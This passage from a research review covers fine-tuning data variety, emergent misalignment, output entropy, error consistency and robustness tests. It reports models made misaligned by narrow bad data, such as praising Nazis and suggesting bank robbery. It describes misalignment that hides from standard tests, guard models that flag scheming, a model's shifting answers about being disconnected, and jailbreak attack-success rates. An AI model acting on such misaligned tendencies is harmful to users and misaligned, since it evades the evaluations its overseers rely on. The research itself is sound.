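Real instructions are very unevenly distributed, so the researchers also made some rules much more common than others in the training data. Models trained on 1,000 rules then failed, because too many of the rules became too rare to help, while models trained on 10,000 or more performed almost as well as before.

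These models were all trained from scratch. To test a pretrained model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When the fine-tuning data contained few distinct instructions, this model too was correct only on sentences that needed no change. It improved as the instructions became more varied.

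### Adding general instructions to coding data

In *Only-IF* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton extended the work to more realistic tasks. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another open model, to apply rules of algebra such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to long expressions. To use this rule on (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², the model has to recognise that a stands for 2x + 5 and b for 3y − 6. Every model had 50,000 training examples, and those trained on more rules did better on rules they had never seen.

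They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model pretrained for programming, on coding exercises, some of which they replaced with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the average score on four programming tests.

| Coding examples | General examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 |
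| 16,000 | 4,000 | 66.0 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the coding data with general examples helped slightly more than adding 55,000 coding examples. Replacing more than a tenth helped less, presumably because it left too little coding data. A second coding model, CodeQwen-7B, also did best with 2,000 general examples out of 20,000. The gains are small, however. On HumanEval, one of the four tests, training on the best mixture led to ten more correct solutions out of 164 than training on coding data alone. Ordinary variation between runs could account for part of that difference.

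Broadening a dataset of mathematics and programming problems produced a larger gain for a general-purpose model. Mistral-7B averaged 39.1 across several tests after training on 20,000 such problems, 41.0 after training on 40,000, and 44.9 after training on 20,000 examples of which half were general instructions. Most of this last gain came from a test of instruction following, where the score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. Without that test, the average rose only from 47.3 to 49.0. The general instructions therefore helped mainly with the kind of task they contained, as in the experiments on filtered web text.

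Later evidence on safety data is mixed. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) examines guard models, language models that flag bad behaviour by other models. Training one guard model on several kinds of failure made it better at recognising scheming, a kind of failure absent from its training data. For other kinds of failure it had not been trained on, the more varied training made little difference or reduced the share it caught.

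### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow subject can change its behaviour far outside that subject, an effect they called emergent misalignment. As Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the original dataset consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. After fine-tuning on it, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

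The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers only some of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted misalignment rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. A user could therefore ask such a model many questions without noticing anything wrong.

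Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Correct advice on the same subjects caused none, so a narrow subject alone was not enough to produce the effect.

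Fine-tuning on good answers can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused the most misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

The insecure-code dataset is ambiguous in the same way as the question-formation data of Qin and colleagues. Every example fits both a narrow rule, such as "write insecure code when asked for Python", and a broad one, such as "give harmful answers". Nothing in the data favours the narrow rule, and Soligo and colleagues (2026, cited in Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*) argue that models learn the broad rule more easily. Uniform training data therefore do not guarantee predictable behaviour, because a model can generalise from them in several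 ways.

### When the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds. Three others showed the effect with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference on a ten-point scale was 0.99 points with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant). Fine-tuning on narrow data can thus make results vary between runs, as well as change the average result in unexpected ways.

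Misalignment usually appeared late. The models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this level after 8 of about 40 training steps and then quickly became misaligned. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Stopping early avoided the problem in every case, although it sometimes left as much as a quarter of the task unlearned.

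Each model went through 5,400 examples once, in batches of 128. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen about 1,000 of them. The later misalignment may have required more distinct examples, as success on new rewriting rules did, or just more parameter updates. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing training on many distinct examples with training on a few repeated ones, over the same number of steps. If misalignment depends on the number of distinct examples rather than the number of updates, variety in the data strengthens an unwanted generalisation in the same way as a wanted one.

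Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a closer link between learning the task and becoming misaligned. In most of their runs, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. When training a model on risky financial advice, they also tried several schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. None produced a clearly less misaligned model at the same or a lower loss. The two studies may be compatible, because the loss can keep falling after a model has learned to do the task, as the model becomes more confident in its answers.

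### Which questions are affected

Much of the spread is predictable. Li and colleagues took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and measured each one's distance from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, so distance is a weaker predictor for any single question. In a similar analysis of individual questions, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to explain 20–50% of the variation in scores.

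Misalignment seems to depend more on the task in a prompt than on its subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, created training sets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained on bad medical tutoring was usually more misaligned when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical texts. This may be partly because some prompts make it easier to give a harmful answer. A summary of a mathematical passage, for example, is hard to make harmful without making it incoherent.

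Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content the same. In one dataset, the answers expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos in response to a question about music. In the new version, the user asked for a Python function that returned the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returned the same answer. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across the datasets and models they tested. Data in the form of advice or conversation caused more misalignment, probably because most test questions have that form too.

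Differences in answer length can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment from the first round, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The result comes from a single model, and it mainly casts doubt on claims about how easily good data reverse misalignment, since the researchers did reproduce the original misalignment.

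### Mixing bad examples with good ones

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that making a dataset more varied by adding harmless examples can hide misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset in which 20% of the recipes were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It also answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

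The researchers then mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. GPT-4o fine-tuned on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt also told the model to answer inside a Python template, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. For some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, even when averaged over six seeds.

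The ambiguity described above could explain these results. Ordinary conversations rule out the lesson that every answer should be harmful, but not the lesson that answers should be harmful in contexts that resemble the bad examples. A model that learns the second lesson does well on standard tests but is highly sensitive to small changes in its input. To rule out that lesson, the extra data would have to include good examples in those contexts, such as secure code in the same template.

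Later training on good data may not remove misalignment completely. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured on their test questions. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the coding data.

### Different behaviour behind similar scores

Most studies measure misalignment only by the share of answers that another language model judges harmful. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and invented facts. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, producing 104 models, and measured how much each behaviour had increased on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result.

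The rate on the original eight questions was a reasonable guide to the average change across the eight behaviours, with a correlation of 0.84, but it didn't reliably show which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of zero, so a developer who relied on these questions would have concluded that the dataset had no effect, even though it raised discrimination by 0.18.

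Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may be variation between runs. Loss of ability is another possible cause, since a model with less knowledge will also produce more made-up facts. Ministral-3-14B, which changed the most overall, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability.

The results also differ on the effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues, who mostly used other datasets, found no clear relationship with size, and their most affected model had 14 billion parameters. Insecure code appears to be a weak trigger, so a small model that stays aligned after training on it might still become misaligned after training on bad advice.

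### What does not carry over to pretraining

Fine-tuning changes a model that has already learned a great deal. Wang and colleagues found internal features in GPT-4o that correspond to malicious characters, using a tool they had trained on its pretraining data. Strengthening one of these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A few thousand examples of insecure code probably have such broad effects because they activate something the model learned from a large and varied body of text. A model pretrained on nothing but insecure code would have no malicious character to adopt. Emergent misalignment is therefore not evidence that narrow pretraining data would have the same effect.

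The thresholds do not apply to pretraining either, since nobody can count the instructions in web text. The Llama-2 result supports the general finding that varied instructions help, but the figures of 300 and 1,000 come from small models trained on a single artificial task. Most of the misalignment studies also used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones, whereas pretraining adjusts all of a model's parameters.

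Askin and colleagues come closest to connecting pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained a small model on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers, then trained it to prefer the first answer in all tasks. Finally, they fine-tuned it to give the second answer in one combination of task and subject. The change spread more widely for tasks that the model had learned well. For a hard task, it also spread more widely when the pretraining data had contained a larger share of second answers. This suggests that the pretraining mixture affects how far a later change will spread. However, the second answers were not harmful, and the comparison across tasks covered only six tasks.

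Dubiński and colleagues expect that bad examples in real training data, where good text greatly outnumbers them, could also cause misbehaviour that appears only in similar contexts. Their experiments support this for fine-tuning with as little as 5% insecure code. In pretraining, the share of any one kind of bad example would usually be far smaller, and the model would also see many good examples in similar contexts.

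## How the entropy of the data shows in a model's outputs

When asked the same question repeatedly, models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes gave harmful answers and sometimes ordinary ones. This sampling variation is the kind of unpredictability that depends most directly on the training data, and researchers can measure it in existing models without training new ones.

Suppose that in the training data, "she takes her coffee with" continues with "milk" 70% of the time and "sugar" 30% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data, so a well-fitted model will write "sugar" in about three out of ten samples, and this variation is not an error.

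The software that runs a model can change how much of this variation a user sees:

- Ancestral sampling draws from the model's probabilities as they are.
- Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here means "milk" every time.
- Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set total, such as 90%.
- A temperature setting below 1 favours the likelier tokens. A temperature of 0.5 turns 70% and 30% into 84% and 16%.

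### Why a model's entropy equals its loss

No model matches the probabilities of real text exactly, and a poor fit could in principle make a model overconfident or underconfident. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that when training on cross-entropy has converged, the mean entropy of the model's predictions equals its loss, so on average the model is neither.

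The proof uses logits, the scores that a network gives to the possible next tokens. The network turns a logit z_j into a probability q_j = e^(z_j)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens. If p_j is the probability of the token in the data, then in any one context, measured in nats,

entropy of the prediction = ln Z − Σ q_j · z_j,

loss = ln Z − Σ p_j · z_j.

Multiplying every logit by a number s makes all the predictions more confident if s is above 1 and less confident if s is below 1. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at the rate Σ q_j · z_j − Σ p_j · z_j. A model can rescale its logits by rescaling its final layer, so training adjusts the scale until this rate averages zero over all contexts. The two sums then have the same average, so the average entropy equals the average loss.

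The overconfident model in the first section gave a probability of 0.9 to a token that occurs 70% of the time because its logits were scaled too high. Its loss was 1.58 bits, but the entropy of its prediction was only 0.63 bits. Multiplying the logits by 0.59 lowers the probability to 0.7 and makes both the loss and the entropy 1.36 bits.

In that case, rescaling also makes the prediction perfect, but the equality holds for imperfect models too. Suppose a word follows one phrase 90% of the time and another, equally common phrase 50% of the time, and a model cannot distinguish the two phrases. Its loss is lowest when it gives the word a probability of 0.7 after both. The data have an average entropy of 0.73 bits, while the model's entropy and loss are both 0.88 bits. The difference of 0.15 bits is the model's divergence from the data, which measures what the model has failed to learn. The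 average entropy of a converged model therefore exceeds that of the data by exactly this divergence.

Developers usually stop training before a model has converged, so the equality might not have held in practice. Zucchet and Linderman checked it on four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion, using about two million tokens of each model's training data. Entropy and loss matched closely in both families, so the larger models, which had lower loss, also had lower entropy. The result also explains the similar agreement that Scheibner and colleagues had observed in three of their four models.

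The equality is an average over many contexts, so a model can still be overconfident in some and underconfident in others. It also applies only to the data the model was last trained on. Within these limits, if two models have the same divergence from their training data, the one trained on the higher-entropy corpus will make more uncertain predictions.

### Generated text compared with training text

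The equality describes predictions about real text, but users see text the model generates. Several measurements suggest that this text varies less than human writing.

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took short prefixes from the training data of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo (an older family of open models), had each model continue them, and compared these continuations with those in the data. In their main experiment, prefixes had three to five tokens and continuations had two to four.

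Almost every prefix has only one real continuation, so nobody can estimate the conditional entropy for each prefix separately. The researchers instead measured how similar the texts are to one another. They converted each text to an embedding and put the similarities between all pairs of texts into a matrix, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are never negative and also add up to 1, so the entropy formula can treat them like probabilities:

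H = Σ λ_i · ln(1/λ_i).

The entropy ranges from zero, when all n texts are identical and one eigenvalue is 1, to ln n, when the texts have nothing in common and every eigenvalue is 1/n. The researchers calculated this entropy for the pairs of prefix and continuation, then subtracted the entropy of the prefixes alone to remove the variety that comes from them. They report e to the power of the result, which works as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

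| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Ancestral sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Nucleus sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

The generated text scored lower in every case, and the differences were far larger than the variation between five repeated evaluations. The gap remained in models with about 7 billion parameters. A simpler measure, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, was also lower in generated text. For OLMo, it was 71% in the training data, 56% with ancestral sampling and 28% with greedy decoding.

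These scores are better read as an index of variety than as Shannon conditional entropy. Greedy decoding always gives the same continuation for the same prefix, so its true conditional entropy is zero, but it scores between 176 and 219. Its scores are above zero because the measure treats similar prefixes as partly the same, so their different continuations count as variety.

### Whether the two results conflict

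The results are compatible because they concern different probabilities, contexts and measures, even though it seems that a model that is less certain than its data should write more varied text than the data contain.

Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling reduce variety because they discard some of the model's probabilities. Ancestral sampling uses all of them, but its scores were still 8% to 12% below those of the training data, so decoding explains the largest gaps but not all of them.

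The difference in contexts could explain the rest. Zucchet and Linderman measured entropy on predictions that followed real text, whereas a model generating text continues its own words from the second token onwards. If it drifts into a repetitive passage, it may assign nearly all the probability to a single token at each step. This would make the output less varied without affecting the equality, because real text seldom contains such passages.

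The effect of sequence length fits this explanation. With GPT-Neo and ancestral sampling, the gap was 8% for prefixes of 8 tokens and continuations of 16. It grew to 11% when Wu and Farnia lengthened the continuations to 64 tokens, and shrank to 2% when they instead lengthened the prefixes to 32.

The measures also capture different things. If a model gives "big" and "large" equal probability, the choice adds a full bit of token entropy, but the two versions of the sentence have nearly the same embedding. A model could therefore have higher token entropy than its data and still produce a narrower range of content. Neither paper compares one model's token entropy on real text with its token entropy on its own ancestral samples, which would show how much each explanation contributes.

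The models seem able to produce some of the missing variety. Wu and Farnia generated ten continuations for each prefix and gave more weight to the less typical ones. This raised the diversity score by 3% to 4% without retraining.

### A comparison with general English

Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, compared generated text with general human English, using the Open American National Corpus, instead of with a model's own training data. He asked 18 models to write essays on about a thousand subjects, including countries, apples, mammals and physical constants. He then estimated how uncertain each symbol is given the preceding ones, for contexts of up to six symbols, and extended the trend to an infinite context.

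| Text | Estimated entropy rate |
|---|---|
| Spoken American English | 1.26 |
| Written American English | 0.72 |
| All models, temperatures up to 1.0 | 0.62 |
| All models, temperatures up to 1.5 | 0.57 |

The direction agrees with the comparison of continuations, but the numbers are much less reliable. The paper gives them in bits per word, yet it describes an alphabet of about 45 letters, digits and signs. Values near 1 would be plausible per character but are far too low per word. Six such characters can also form more than eight billion sequences, so even a hundred million words are too few to estimate how often each one occurs. Scharringhausen acknowledges that his samples are too small for this. At a temperature of 1.5, the estimates for both groups of models were negative, which is impossible for an entropy rate.

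The generated corpus consists entirely of essays, and every model wrote on the same subjects, while the human corpus covers many genres. Essays by 18 people on the same thousand subjects might also score lower than a general corpus, so the difference may not be due to authorship alone. Most of the models had also been fine-tuned, so even exact estimates would not show how pretraining data affect outputs.

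### How fine-tuning changes the entropy of outputs

Zucchet and Linderman also tested OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Its entropy fell on both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data. Entropy still equalled loss on the fine-tuning data, but not on the pretraining data. They attribute the fall to the example answers, which are more predictable than web text. On this account, the model takes on the entropy of its most recent training data, in fine-tuning as in pretraining.

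The training objective matters as well as the data. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger teacher. A developer can minimise the divergence in either direction:

- Forward divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, penalises the student for ruling out anything the teacher might write.
- Reverse divergence, Σ q · log(q/p), penalises the student for writing anything the teacher would not.

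Zucchet and Linderman trained a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using three teachers of different sizes. With every teacher, training with forward divergence raised the student's entropy and training with reverse divergence lowered it. Whether the training solutions came from the teacher or the student had an effect two to three times smaller. They ran each setting only once, but the direction of the results was the same throughout. Two models can therefore learn from the same problems and teacher and still differ in how much their answers vary.

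*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) argues that earlier work overlooked the length of outputs when it concluded that fine-tuning makes them less diverse. Fine-tuned models often write longer answers, and many measures of diversity fall as a text gets longer. The share of distinct words, for example, drops because longer texts reuse common words.

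They instead add up the entropy of every choice along an answer, including the choice of when to stop, and average this total over many answers. They prove that the result equals the entropy of the complete answer, including its length. A model that writes 400 tokens at 1 bit each has a higher total (400 bits) than one that writes 100 tokens at 2 bits each (200 bits), even though its individual choices are more predictable.

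The study compared the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task, every model wrote 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. In the table, the effective number of choices per token is e to the power of the entropy per token, and the totals are in bits.

| Task and model | Choices per token, before | Choices per token, after | Total entropy, before | Total entropy, after |
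|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 80 | 58 |
| Coding, Gemma 3 | 2.60 | 1.04 | 710 | 23 |
| Stories, Llama 3.1 | 7.40 | 2.93 | 1,904 | 680 |
| Stories, Qwen3 | 3.57 | 2.28 | 642 | 655 |
| Stories, Gemma 3 | 7.98 | 2.22 | 998 | 1,287 |

Entropy per token fell in all twelve combinations of model and task, so the usual conclusion holds even when length is taken into account. Total entropy fell in ten. It rose clearly only for Gemma's stories, and the small rise for Qwen's stories is within the margin of error. The published figures imply that Gemma's average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120, which more than offset the lower entropy per token.

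Length can therefore reverse a comparison, but it did so in only one case here. The total is also of limited use for judging stories, because at 998 bits a model already has practically no chance of writing the same story twice, and a higher total does not show whether the plots differ more.

Cheng and colleagues measured variety in content separately, using the distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. At equal length and equal entropy per token, the fine-tuned models' answers varied less in meaning than the pretrained models' answers. But across prompts, variety in meaning rose about three times as steeply with token entropy after fine-tuning as before. One reading is that much of a pretrained model's uncertainty is about wording, while a fine-tuned model is uncertain mostly where the content could go in different directions. The data are correlations across prompts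 and models, so they don't show which part of fine-tuning would cause this.

Before fine-tuning, a model's longer answers to a prompt usually had less entropy per token than its shorter ones, as one would expect if the model had begun to repeat itself. After fine-tuning, the correlation between length and entropy per token was higher in 11 of the 12 combinations. For Qwen3 on coding, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61.

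### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Variation does no harm when several continuations are equally good, as with milk and sugar. When a question has one right answer, any variation means that some of the answers are wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is of this inconsistent kind. They split it into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

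Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

The table shows this calculation for a question with four options, of which A is correct. It uses squared error, one of the versions in the paper. Each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others.

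| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| A 40% of the time; B, C and D 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A 90% of the time; B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row has the highest ratio, even though it is right nine times out of ten and its answers vary far less than those of the model above it. Error-incoherence describes the remaining errors, so it can rise while a model becomes more accurate and more consistent.

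Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all released in 2025. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The tasks were:

- MMLU, and a multiple-choice test of advanced science called GPQA;
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software and automated tests check the result;
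- questions about a model's attitude to matters such as being switched off.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers from each model to each question. For MMLU and GPQA, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets with three samples for each. The variance on these two benchmarks therefore combines sampling variation with some sensitivity to the input. It does not include differences between training seeds, because the researchers did not retrain any of the models. They also did not vary the training data, so the study cannot show how much of the variance comes from the entropy of the data and how much from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the difficulty of the questions.

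### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest finding is that, in all of the tasks, errors were more inconsistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason longest on questions that are hard for them. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. However, the models still determined the length of their answers, and a model may write more when it has already made a mistake.

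For the open-ended safety questions, which have no single correct answer, the researchers measured only how much the embeddings of the answers varied. This variation also generally rose with the length of reasoning. In one of the most variable cases, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about being disconnected in almost every sample.

A likely reason is that the risk of error from random choices adds up over a long solution. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a solution of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the solution will go wrong unless the model corrects it. The distillation experiments are consistent with this. When Zucchet and Linderman sampled at a temperature of 1, the students with raised entropy solved fewer mathematics problems than the original model, but at a temperature of 0.6, all twelve students scored slightly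 above it.

Model size had no uniform effect on the consistency of errors. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

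Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The models always chose the most probable token, so the variance came from their starting points, not from sampling.

The researchers predict from these results that when more capable systems fail on hard tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited. On hard questions, a higher ratio can simply mean that larger models have removed more of their consistent errors than of their inconsistent ones. The researchers also believe that the goals in their tasks were well specified, and warn that consistent errors could dominate where developers train a model towards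 the wrong objective.

Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. Averaging o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 samples per GPQA question reduced the variance in proportion to the size of the group, without changing the bias. Allowing models more reasoning also made errors slightly more consistent, except with Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging requires many answers to the same question, but a system that acts in the world often cannot undo its first attempt.

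## Tests on unusual and adversarial inputs

Averaging many answers to a question reduces sampling variation but not input sensitivity. Researchers test for input sensitivity with unusual inputs, which are rare or absent in the model's training data, and with adversarial inputs, which are found by searching for inputs that make the model fail. The most informative studies train versions of a model on different data and run the same tests on each.

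### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer normally splits a given text the same way every time, although its vocabulary allows other splits. For example, "revolution" may be stored as a single token, but it can also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or into ten single letters. Each split gives the model a different input, even though the text is the same.

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, then tested it on text split into tokens in the usual way and on text split at random.

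| Splits in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on usual splits | Change on random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Usual splits only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| One extra cut per ten tokens | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| One extra cut per ten tokens, drawn evenly from all possible splits | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| One extra cut per two tokens | 94.8% | −0.5 points |

Training on varied splits almost removed the sensitivity without lowering accuracy on ordinary text, but it helped less when the researchers searched for the split most likely to cause an error. The conventionally trained model's accuracy then fell from 94% to 6.1%, and the accuracy of a model trained on evenly drawn splits still fell to 69.6%. A model can therefore look much safer in a test on random inputs than it is against someone trying to break it.

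Random splitting raises the entropy of the training tokens without adding information about what the text means. This noise is useful because it varies only something that should not affect the answer, so the model learns to ignore it. The random tokens that Ru and colleagues appended to web text did not teach their models to ignore such variation.

The loss of 29.8 points comes from a task that depends unusually heavily on how text is split, since the model has to know the letters inside each token. Steger and colleagues also tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using ten worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Heavily split questions lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 72.3% on the letter task, but only from 78.2% to 73.8% on school science questions and from 81.4% to 80.2% on everyday physical reasoning. An ordinary user cannot cause the problem by typing the same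 text, because the tokenizer will split it in the usual way.

The evidence on pretraining is more limited. The researchers pretrained two versions of a 50-million-parameter model on OpenWebText, one with varied splits and one without, then fine-tuned both on usual splits. Varied pretraining made the model much better at the letter task, but its accuracy still dropped as the test splits became more unusual. Most of the protection against this drop came from also varying the splits during fine-tuning.

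### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers often remove insulting and hateful text from pretraining data so that the model will not imitate it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 5% and 25% of the data, and the researchers trained two models with different seeds at each level.

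As the share of toxic text in the training data rose, up to 20%, the models wrote more toxic text. They also became easier to correct afterwards, particularly by steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes without changing its parameters. To steer the models, the researchers first trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the activity of individual attention heads. Each classifier gave a direction in that activity along which toxicity increases. During generation, the researchers shifted the activity of 30 heads in the opposite direction.

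Steering has side effects if the toxicity direction overlaps with the direction of something else. Suppose that v is the direction for toxicity and w the direction for another concept, both of length 1. A push of size s along v also moves the activity by s · (v · w) along w. If v · w is 0.8, a push of 10 moves the other concept by 8; if it is 0.1, the other concept moves by only 1. Li and colleagues call the largest such overlap a feature's entanglement:

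E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all other features j.

The hypothesis was that rare features would be more entangled, because a network with more features than dimensions has to fit several into the same space. In a toy experiment that supported this, tiny transformers with four internal dimensions were trained on twelve repeating sequences, some rarer than others. The rare sequences became less entangled as they became more common. In the OLMo models, the toxicity classifiers were about 1 percentage point more accurate on average when a quarter of the data was toxic, and more heads had high accuracy.

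The table compares models trained on clean text with models trained on text that was 10% toxic, the share that worked best with steering. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and loss is measured on ordinary web text. Attack success is the share of 200 harmful requests for which an automated search found a prompt that made the model comply.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity, two sets of prompts | Loss | Attack success |
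|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 and 31.2 | 2.60 | 80% |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 and 20.4 | 2.72 | not reported |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 and 13.3 | 2.88 | 46% |
| 10% toxic | none | 49.5 and 46.1 | 2.62 | 82% |
| 10% toxic | medium | 8.2 and 14.3 | 2.85 | not reported |
| 10% toxic | strong | 2.6 and 7.1 | 3.23 | 38.5% |

Training on toxic text did not by itself make the model more resistant to attacks. It taught the model to represent toxicity more distinctly, but that doesn't reduce toxic output unless another method makes use of it. Steering does so, and works better when the representation is more distinct. Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, also worked better on the model trained with 10% toxic text, lowering its toxicity scores to 27.5 and 13.0, compared with 38.9 and 29.7 for the clean model. The attack tests covered steering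 but not preference training.

The gain against attacks is weak evidence. The difference between 46% and 38.5% is 15 requests out of 200, and if the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. Strong steering also did more damage to the model trained with toxic data, raising its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the other model. It may have failed to comply with some requests because it could not write coherently. The larger damage is surprising because less entanglement should mean fewer side effects. Perhaps the same steering setting pushes that model's activity further.

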